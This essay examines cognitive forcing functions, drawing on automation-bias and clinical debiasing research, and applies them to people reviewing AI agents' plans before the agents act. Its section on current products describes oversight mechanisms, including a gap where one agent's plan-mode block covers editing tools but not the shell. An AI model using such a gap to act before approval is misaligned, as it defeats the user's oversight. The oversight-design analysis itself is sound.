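# Cognitive forcing functions and the review of an AI agent's plan before it acts

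## Forcing functions, overreliance and plan review

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think before proceeding. Clinicians developed the idea to reduce errors in diagnosis, and researchers later applied it to people who take advice from AI. A newer use is with AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or making purchases. Many agents can now show the user a written plan before they act, and the user has to judge whether the plan is good.

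Suppose an office worker asks an agent to tidy a folder that the whole team shares. The agent looks through the folder and shows this plan:

1. List every file with its size and the date of its last change.
2. Delete duplicates, keeping the newest copy of each file.
3. Move files that nobody has opened for a year to an archive.
4. Rename the remaining files so that each name begins with a date.
5. Remove empty subfolders.

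Suppose a worker is reviewing an agent's plan that includes deleting duplicate files. The plan reads sensibly, and pressing the "approve" button below it takes a second. Now suppose the button stays grey until the worker answers the question "Which files would this delete that a colleague might still need?" Answering well requires thinking about what the agent will count as a duplicate. The worker might remember that the legal team keeps a signed contract next to a later, unsigned draft with the same name, but might also just type "none" and press the button.

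### Forcing a response and forcing thought

The term "forcing function" comes from design. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the psychologist Donald Norman defines it as a physical constraint under which failure at one stage prevents the next step. The simplest example is a car that will not start without its key. Safety engineers use several kinds. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order, as when an automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. A lock-in keeps an operation going, as when a program refuses to close until the user has saved the work or declined to. A lockout keeps people away from danger, as when a gate on the ground-floor stairs, found in many American public buildings, stops people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement.

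The "approve" button in the folder example is an interlock. The agent cannot start until the user presses it.

Interlocks work best when the machine can check the condition that matters, such as whether a key is in the ignition. They work less well when the condition is a proxy for a state of mind, as two of Norman's examples show. Train drivers and chainsaw operators often have to hold down a spring-loaded control, the "dead man's switch", so that the machine stops if they collapse. Some operators tied the control down or put a weight on the pedal, so designers introduced controls that need medium pressure, repeated presses or replies to queries. In the second example, Norman admits that he usually leaves a program by quitting without saving, waiting for the warning about unsaved work, and saving from there. He adds that many people will deliberately disable a forcing function that gets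 in their way.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study how people review AI plans, describe cognitive forcing functions as designs that compel the user to engage cognitively with the task in order to proceed. Software cannot observe thought, so an interface can only compel observable behaviour, such as a click, a thirty-second wait or a typed sentence. A well-chosen question makes the user more likely to think about the task, but the user can always respond without doing so. This also makes trial results hard to interpret. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports a randomised trial in medicine that found no benefit, but could not determine whether the tool had failed or the participants had never really engaged with it.

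In medicine, clinicians at first applied cognitive forcing to themselves. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry promoted cognitive forcing strategies as habits of mind, and *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* still describes such a strategy as a deliberate choice to reason analytically where intuition may mislead. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the experiment that brought the idea to AI recommendations, uses the term for interventions at the time of the decision, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative. It distinguishes these from teaching people about bias beforehand. Plan review is an intervention of this kind because it comes between the user and the agent's first action.

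### Fast and slow thinking

The usual theory behind these steps is the dual-process account of the mind, which holds that people reach decisions in one of two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes effort. Because rules of thumb work well enough for most daily decisions, people rarely switch to System 2, and they make predictable mistakes when the rules fail. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) attributes medical errors mostly to faulty thinking rather than missing knowledge.

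Buçinca and colleagues use the account to explain why users kept accepting bad AI recommendations even when designers added explanations to help them notice bad reasoning. Weighing every explanation takes effort, so people seem to form a general impression of how competent the AI is and act on that. The mere presence of an explanation can then raise their trust. Users may treat a plan the same way. In principle, a plan lets the user check that the agent has understood the request and will carry it out properly. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that a plan is itself complex AI output, which people may accept because it looks coherent. A forcing function is meant to interrupt the quick judgement and prompt the slow one.

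Psychologists dispute whether thinking divides into two kinds. Speed, effort and awareness do not always go together, and a person can spend a long time justifying a first impression. Buçinca and colleagues caution that fast pattern-matching is a large part of expertise. An administrator who dislikes a plan at first glance may be drawing on years of experience with ruined folders.

Forcing functions can work without the whole theory being true, though. They require only that people often accept output without checking it and that an interruption can get them to check. The first claim has good support, but support for the second is weaker. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* notes that early researchers on bias, including Daniel Kahneman, were pessimistic about correcting it. Some errors also have little to do with speed. *Mitigating Evidentiary Bias in Planning and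 Policy-Making* attributes some basic errors, of the sort checklists address, to fast thinking under time pressure, but notes that bias has other causes. The office worker could think slowly and carefully about the plan and still not know that the legal team needs the older file.

### Automation bias

Evidence that people accept machine output without checking it predates modern AI, and much of it comes from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

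In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes the classic experiment she published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

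The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events in the flights, which created a chance for an error of omission. For six others, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, creating a chance for an error of commission.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. The aid had changed how people watched the gauges. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. There is no comparison group for this result, because participants without the aid had no directives to follow.

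The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid was right most of the time and helped when it was. Participants followed the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but on average they believed it announced about 81%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. A warning that "the AI can make mistakes" probably does little by itself, since these participants had been told the same about the aid.

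Pilots in a related trial did no better than the students in the laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

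Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Showing half of the participants the word "Verify" with every directive made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member or telling participants during training that they must verify every directive. Only training that explained errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them helped. It reduced the average number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce errors of omission.

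The "Verify" label was only a reminder, because participants could respond to the directive at once with the label on the screen. Its failure therefore does not show that forcing functions fail, but it does show that telling people to check, even at the right moment, may achieve nothing. The success of the training is harder to reconcile with the theory. Buçinca and colleagues read the clinical studies as showing that steps at the moment of decision work better than teaching, but here the teaching worked and the prompt did not.

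Both kinds of error can also occur in plan review. The worker commits an error of commission by approving the deletion of "duplicates" that are not duplicates. Failing to notice that the plan lacks a backup is an error of omission, and arguably harder to avoid, because nothing on the screen points to the missing step. Checking is also harder for the worker than it was for Skitka's students, who had gauges in front of them that were always right. The worker would have to open the folder, compare files and perhaps ask a colleague.

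### Overreliance and underreliance

Researchers on AI advice usually sort each decision by two facts: whether the AI's output was right, and whether the user accepted it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, stress cases in which the person would have chosen better without the AI. The broader definition is more practical for plans because nobody knows what plan the user would have written.

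The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. In plan review, subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate, the share of faulty plans that reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 65% of faulty plans, the detection rate is 35%. The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that users reject. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can't see either overreliance or underreliance, and a careless reviewer can look good.

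For example, suppose an agent produces 100 plans, of which 90 are sound and 10 faulty. A user who approves everything makes 10 mistakes. A more careful user catches 6 of the faulty plans but also refuses 9 of the sound ones, and so makes 13 mistakes, 4 faulty approvals and 9 needless refusals. These two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. Refusing a sound plan adds a few minutes of replanning, while approving a faulty one may lose the signed contract. Leaving aside the time spent on reviewing, the careful user does better overall if a faulty approval does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless refusal.

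A forcing function can also make users more suspicious of every plan without helping them tell sound plans from faulty ones. They will then reject more of both, so overreliance will fall but underreliance will rise. Only a test that includes both sound and faulty plans can distinguish this outcome from the better one, in which users tell the two apart more often.

### Plan review in current products

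In plan review, the user must approve, edit or reject an agent's plan before the agent acts. It is most developed in coding agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch to "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026 version), the agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits to the code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan directly in a text editor. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent work in "auto mode", approve it but review each edit individually, or keep planning.

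Choosing auto mode accepts the plan and hands the review of later actions to a second AI model, the classifier, which blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. A user who picks this mode will see few further requests for approval, so the plan may be the last thing a person reads before the work is done.

xAI, another AI company, has built its coding agent along similar lines. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, updated in July 2026, the user can comment on single lines of the plan and send it back for changes. The agent can enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, and the user still has to review the plan even after setting the agent to approve everything else automatically. The block has a hole in it, however. It covers the agent's editing tools but not the shell, the command line through which the agent can also write to files. Norman's car has no second ignition.

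Plan modes have spread beyond the main coding agents. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the data company's agent has a read-only planning mode but starts work at once by default. Zapier's *ChatGPT Work* describes a plan mode in OpenAI's agent for office tasks, in which the user approves a strategy before the work begins. Notion's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes one meant for large changes to documents and databases, in which the agent asks clarifying questions before it builds the plan. These questions make the user think about the task, but they come before the plan exists, so they cannot test whether the user has read it.

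Plan review is optional in most of these products, and one is phasing it out. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an agent that operates a web browser. As of August 2026, the older version of its side panel could show a plan that named the websites the agent would visit and the approach it would take. Once the user approved the plan, the agent worked on its own within those limits, but asked again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel shows no plan. By default it screens each action automatically, though users can choose to approve actions one at a time.

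That last arrangement relies on permission prompts, each of which asks the user to approve one action while the agent works. In the folder example, a prompt might name a single file and ask whether to delete it. Unlike the word "duplicates" in the plan, the prompt identifies the exact file, so a worker who recognises the contract can save it. But the prompt does not show how the deletion fits into the whole task, and a large folder could produce hundreds of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users cannot start a big task and walk away when every file change and command needs approval, and Claude Code users approve nearly all such requests. On Anthropic's individual and team plans, Claude Code now starts in auto mode, without routine prompts.

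The other alternative is to check the finished work. OpenAI presents ChatGPT Work as a tool that produces a finished file for the user to review, and tells teams to check sources, assumptions and calculations before anyone acts on the result. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files freely while the user reviews the changes afterwards. Checking afterwards suits drafts and code, where the reviewer sees the real result and can usually undo it, but it suits the shared folder badly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mistake that would have remained text in a chat can become a deleted file or a leaked secret once an agent works in live software. A worker who inspects the tidied folder will see neatly named files and nothing to show that the contract is missing.

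Plan review therefore has the advantage of coming while a wrong approach is still easy to correct. But current products require little of the user at that point. In Claude Code, xAI's agent and the older Chrome panel, the user can approve a plan of any length with one selection, key press or click. These approval steps are forcing functions in Norman's sense, because the software holds the agent back until the user responds, but it cannot tell whether the user has read anything. In xAI's agent, the approval screen opens even when the plan is empty.

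## Asking clinicians to reconsider a diagnosis

It is harder to make users think about a plan than to make them respond to an approval screen. Doctors have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years, because a misdiagnosis often begins with a plausible first impression that the doctor never revisits.

### Croskerry's three levels

In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them through metacognition, or attending to their own thinking. Croskerry proposed cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules for doing this in situations where intuition tends to fail, and described three levels of them: universal, generic and specific.

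A universal strategy applies to every decision. For example, a doctor near the end of a night shift might reconsider their first impression of each patient before acting on it, knowing that tired people take mental shortcuts.

A generic strategy guards against one kind of error wherever it might occur. Doctors who find one fracture on an X-ray tend to stop looking, an error psychologists call search satisficing, so the strategy is to look for a second one every time. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* suggests questions for any case, such as which diagnosis is second most likely and which one the doctor must not miss.

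A specific strategy deals with one known diagnostic error. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's summary of Croskerry's paper gives the example of a doctor who mistakes an injury inside the skull for drunkenness. To follow the matching strategy, the doctor would never blame alcohol for a patient's confusion before ruling out a head injury.

These strategies differ in how much medical knowledge they include. "Go back over your first impression" includes none, so the doctor has to supply all of it. The rule about drunkenness names the danger to look for, so even a doctor who would not have thought of a head injury can follow it.

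### Training and prompts

*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) classifies courses on bias and simulated cases with a built-in trap as educational strategies, because they prepare doctors in advance. Prompts at the moment of decision include the question "what else could this be?" and the diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider before committing to a diagnosis. A doctor might also look for evidence for the opposite conclusion, or rule out the worst case first.

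Croskerry's strategies fall between training and prompts, because doctors learn them in training but have to remember and apply them at the bedside. Croskerry and colleagues explain that forcing functions vary in strength. Removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards makes a deadly mistake impossible, whereas a cognitive forcing strategy works only if the doctor deliberately uses it. With a prompt on a screen, the doctor at least doesn't have to remember the strategy.

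Much of this advice was given before there was evidence for it. In 2013 Croskerry and colleagues listed nine kinds of forcing function and had no published examples for four of them, including the rule about the worst case.

### Telling doctors to think harder

The simplest prompt is an instruction to take care. Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical reasoning at McMaster University (and is not the design writer Donald Norman), tested this with Sherbino and Dore in *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014). They told some trainee doctors to be careful, thorough and reflective with a set of written cases, and told others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate.

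Extra time can also lead people to report more problems without making them better at telling real problems from false ones. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave participants between one and twenty seconds to make a diagnosis. With more time, they correctly identified slightly more problems but also reported more that were not there. Overall accuracy barely changed between five and twenty seconds.

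Training in Croskerry's strategies did no better in its first experimental test on medical students. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2015) studied 191 students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation, training 145 in the strategies and using the other 46 as a control group. At the end, all the students worked through computer-based cases. Two cases had a second diagnosis that a student might miss after finding the first. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that a student might overlook in favor of a more familiar one. Two more had no second diagnosis, to identify students who searched too far.

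| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Found the second diagnosis | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis where there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with only 46 students in the control group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Both groups named a false second diagnosis more often than they found a real one. Many of these students were willing to keep looking after the first answer, but they seem to have had more trouble telling a real second diagnosis from a false one.

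Sherbino and colleagues tested training without any on-screen reminder for students to use it. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, Eoin O'Sullivan and Susie Schofield report a trial that included an on-screen prompt. They recruited 300 doctors and medical students online and gave them ten short cases, each meant to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of the participants had to complete a checklist before they could continue. The checklist, whose initials spelled "SLOW", asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be.

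About three-quarters of the recruits gave up or gave unusable answers. The paper reports analysing 76 people, but its tables cover 74, with 37 in each group. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 out of ten cases right and the control group got 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. O'Sullivan and Schofield had calculated that they needed about 168 participants, so this trial too could have missed a small effect.

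The checklist may have failed because the people who used it answered its four questions too quickly to reconsider their diagnoses. They took only about eleven seconds longer per case, or less than two minutes over all ten cases, and the difference was not statistically significant.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 other students and doctors to think aloud while they worked on the cases, three-quarters of them with the checklist. These participants liked the checklist, changed their minds slightly more often with it, and made safer plans for the patient even when the diagnosis didn't improve. People who talk through their reasoning in front of a researcher probably find it harder to skip the questions. The interviews are weak evidence that the checklist works, because the researchers judged the improvement themselves and one of them had known some of the participants for years.

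One of the ten cases tested whether participants took account of how common a disease is, and 73 of the 74 got it wrong. O'Sullivan and Schofield designed the cases to need no advanced knowledge, but being asked "Sure?" will not teach someone how to combine the frequency of a disease with a test result if they have never learned to do it.

Other trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial on bipolar disorder in children, in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a quasi-experiment in which final-year medical students taught about bias did better than a control group on cases with common biases built in. Training on bias can help, at least on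 cases that resemble the lesson, but it has not done so reliably.

### Structured reflection

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed a more demanding prompt, called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

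Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and the doctor's first diagnosis is a heart attack. The pain and the patient's sweating support that diagnosis. But the pain is tearing and spreads to the back, blood pressure differs between the arms, and the heart tracing doesn't show the changes the doctor would expect from a heart attack. Working through these findings could lead the doctor to suspect a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, which needs very different treatment.

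Mamede and colleagues tested the method in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Availability bias is the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. HealthDay reported that 18 first-year and 18 second-year trainees in internal medicine first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly, without analysis. Four of these resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, the trainees returned to those four and used structured reflection.

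The lookalike cases misled the second-year trainees, whose average accuracy score was 1.55 on those cases and 2.19 on the others. The first-years showed no such effect, scoring 2.03 on the lookalikes and 1.42 on the others. Reflection then improved accuracy in both groups.

The trainees reflected on cases they had already diagnosed, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second try. Other evidence suggests that a second try alone does little. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues let trainees diagnose cases quickly and then choose which ones to revisit, with no structured steps. Half of the cases contained errors, but the trainees changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those.

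Guided reflection also failed in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). In that study, 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnosed fictional cases from first impressions or with a short or long form of guided reflection, and neither form improved accuracy. An earlier review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016), had found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped.

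In pooled results, reflection modestly improves diagnosis. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, estimates the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a newer meta-analysis of 29 studies with 2,732 participants, is more relevant to reviewing a plan because it covers tools for use at work. Results varied considerably, partly because three studies had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. Without those three, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which would lift an average doctor to about the 58th percentile.

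What a prompt asks for may explain some of this variation. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) reports that the benefits were largest when instructions made doctors confront the evidence in the case, while other forms of reflection gave contradictory results. In a direct comparison of two checklists, one that listed 25 diagnoses that could fit the case improved accuracy, while one that asked about flaws in the participant's thinking had no significant benefit. However, the 2022 meta-analysis could not identify any feature that made some tools work better than others. It is plausible that specific prompts work better, but the evidence comes from only a handful of studies.

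### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that the prompts have weak results because they treat the wrong cause. In their view, errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and the cause is lack of access to the right knowledge. If so, a doctor who does not know that unequal blood pressure in the arms can point to a torn aorta will not list it as evidence against a heart attack, however long they reflect.

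Pelaccia and colleagues argue that diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge rather than faults in reasoning. They advise teachers to stop teaching debiasing and instead give trainees more cases, mixed so that they learn to tell similar conditions apart. In one study they cite, students who learned to read heart tracings from mixed examples were about 50% more accurate on a new test, a far larger gain than most debiasing trials report.

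Croskerry's side replies that studies of real errors suggest the opposite. According to *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, which Croskerry wrote with Samuel Campbell and David Petrie, about 75% of diagnostic failures appear to have a cognitive origin, and several studies have not found gaps in knowledge to be a significant cause. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that attributed only about 3% to such gaps.

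That figure depends on how the investigators classified each error. In one type of case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white blood cell count, even though the count had been stable and the patient had a bone marrow disease. The investigators classed this as faulty reasoning because the doctor had given one finding too much weight. But a doctor who did not know how the disease affects white cells would have made the same mistake.

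Hindsight makes judgements about bias in diagnosis even less reliable. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked members of a society for improving diagnosis to identify biases in written cases. The members agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance. They found twice as many biases when the last sentence of a case revealed that the diagnosis was wrong as when the diagnosis was right.

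Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie also respond to the failed trials, arguing that casual or limited training is unlikely to change habits built up over years of practice. They say debiasing needs to be explicit, forceful and sustained, probably through several methods and possibly with forcing functions, and that its effects will fade without lifelong maintenance. By that standard, training during a four-week rotation was unlikely to work. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can always blame a failed trial on too little training. It may explain why evidence for debiasing is missing, but a long, intensive programme would still have to reduce errors in practice to provide that evidence.

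Missing knowledge cannot explain every misdiagnosis either, because gaining information can make doctors less accurate. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 trainees read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed a set of cases. They scored an average of 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease.

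Much of the dispute is about doctors who know the right answer but do not think of it. The second-year trainees in Mamede's experiment improved when they reflected on the same cases, so they already knew enough to do better. Croskerry would say that a recent case had biased them, and Norman that they had failed to retrieve what they knew. A structured prompt can help in either case, but reflection cannot supply a fact the doctor never learned. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats bias and gaps in knowledge as comparable causes of diagnostic failure, which fits the evidence better than blaming only one of them.

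### What a plan reviewer has to know

A general instruction such as "Please review this plan carefully" should therefore do little to improve the review. Norman's trainees took longer over each case but were no more accurate, and the word "Verify" did not help the students in Skitka's simulator. Asking "Are you sure?" before approval is not much better, especially if the user can answer in a second or two.

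The steps of deliberate reflection suggest more useful questions. The office worker could list what in the agent's plan fits the request, what conflicts with it, and what a good plan would include that this one lacks. The last question could lead the worker to notice the missing backup.

It will do so only if the worker knows that a backup is a sensible precaution. Similarly, asking about files a colleague might still need helps a worker who remembers the signed contract. Someone who joined the company last week might think hard and honestly answer "none". If the answer is an obstacle to approval, the new employee might instead reject a sound plan out of unease, much as Sherbino's students named diagnoses that were not there.

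The interface can supply some of what the worker lacks. It could show each pair of files that the agent counts as duplicates, with their dates and the names of the people who last opened them. Like the list of 25 diagnoses in the checklist experiment, this list would show the worker possibilities they might not have thought of. The worker might then notice that only one of two supposed duplicates is signed. If the decision depends on something that only the legal team knows, the software would do better to ask them.

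Reflection also takes time. In an editorial on Mamede's 2010 experiment, Steven Pauker and John Wong, two doctors at Tufts Medical Center, objected that it had not measured the extra time. They thought that doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and that nobody had yet shown how to recognise the cases that need it, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). An office worker who approves several of an AI agent's plans a day faces the same difficulty, usually with less training in the subject than a doctor has in medicine.

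## Steps that block a clinical action until it is confirmed

A busy doctor can skip reflection, so hospitals have also added steps that block an order, a prescription or an incision until somebody confirms it. These steps are the closest clinical counterpart to reviewing an AI agent's plan, and researchers have tested them on working doctors with real patients instead of written cases.

### Orders for the wrong patient

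Hospital doctors order drugs, scans and blood tests through software, often with several patients' records open at once. Suppose a doctor is about to order a sedative for one patient when a nurse asks about another. The doctor opens the second record to answer, forgets to switch back, and orders the sedative for the wrong person. The doctor has chosen the right treatment and knows who it is for, but has the wrong record on the screen. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, cite a finding that interruptions cause more than 80% of wrong-patient orders.

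Doctors seldom report these slips, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted them from the logs of the ordering software in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*. Their "retract-and-reorder" method counts cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. The method requires the reorder because clinicians cancel orders for many reasons. At one large health system, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour of placing them in one year, and only about 3% of those were wrong-patient events, according to figures in Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*.

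Adelman and colleagues telephoned the clinicians to check 223 of the detected events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. From this they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The rate was 58 in every 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, and one in six clinicians placed at least one. Voluntary reports had indicated about nine such orders a year at an average hospital.

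The researchers then ran a randomised trial covering 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group used the ordinary software, and the other two had to confirm the patient's identity, each in a different way.

| | What the clinician had to do | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with the ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification alert** | Click once to confirm the name, sex and age on the screen | 16% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%) |
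| **Re-entry** | Enter the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open | 40% lower (29% to 50%) |

The two intervals do not overlap, so re-entry was almost certainly better than the click. The click still had more effect than the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator, perhaps because clinicians had to respond to it before continuing. Re-entry added about 6.6 seconds, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), whereas the alert needed only one click.

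However, the counting method detects only the errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves. In the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723*, an official review of the method, one committee member objected that its link to errors that reach a patient was unclear. The count could even fall because clinicians who had just confirmed a patient's identity became less likely to look back and spot a mistake. More plausibly, unnoticed errors fell along with the ones that clinicians caught, but the trial did not measure unnoticed errors.

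### The pause and the answer

Re-entry takes longer than a click and also requires an answer, and either difference could explain why it worked better. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) offers some evidence about the effect of the extra time. Five emergency departments in New York introduced a box that made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still 25% below the original rate after two years. A short wait and a click therefore achieved a good part of what re-entry had achieved in Adelman's trial. The comparison is rough, because the emergency departments differed from Adelman's hospitals and the study did not assign doctors at random.

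Doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the box, which added about two minutes to a shift. But wrong-patient orders are so rare that preventing one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or roughly 1,300 appearances of the box. The errors counted in that calculation are ones doctors would have caught within minutes anyway. That time is well spent only if the box also prevents errors that nobody would have caught.

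An emergency department in the Bronx had doctors enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and the software raised a second alert if these did not match the record. Near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35% over eight weeks, though the study compared only the periods before and after the change. Garrod and colleagues note that some doctors there reported realising they had the wrong patient before the second alert appeared. These anecdotal reports suggest that re-entry works by making doctors think of the patient they mean to treat, so they may notice that the name on the screen is a different one. A doctor who copies the initials from the screen loses that benefit, and the software cannot detect this.

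Asking for a reason has had less clear results. Lambert (2022) reports on alerts in Chicago and New York that asked clinicians what condition a drug was meant to treat. The rate at which clinicians abandoned an order partway through and placed it for a different patient then rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. The number of orders cancelled after being placed changed only slightly. The question may have helped clinicians notice mistakes in time, but if so, those cancellations should have fallen.

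Displaying the patient's photograph may work as well as any of these steps, since it gives the doctor a face to recognise without interrupting the work. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of such an order in a children's hospital system, about the same reduction as for re-entry. Neither study was a randomised trial, and patients who have a photograph on file may differ from those who do not.

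### A nearly hard stop against two drugs

Confirming the patient's identity does not help when the order itself is dangerous. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a way to stop doctors at two Philadelphia hospitals from prescribing the two together.

Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked, distinguishes three kinds of alert. A soft stop only warns the clinician. A hard stop, in Penn's usage, is a block the clinician cannot override, although this report uses the term for a block that lasts until the user meets a stated condition. Strom used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*,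 the prescriber had to call the pharmacy.

Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new stop or to the hospitals' usual procedure. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the new stop, compared with 20 of 148 (14%) with the usual procedure.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine's announcement said that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying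 that the stop "actually hurt people".

The same board had at first rejected the study because it considered the new stop so obviously better that giving the control group the usual procedure seemed unethical.

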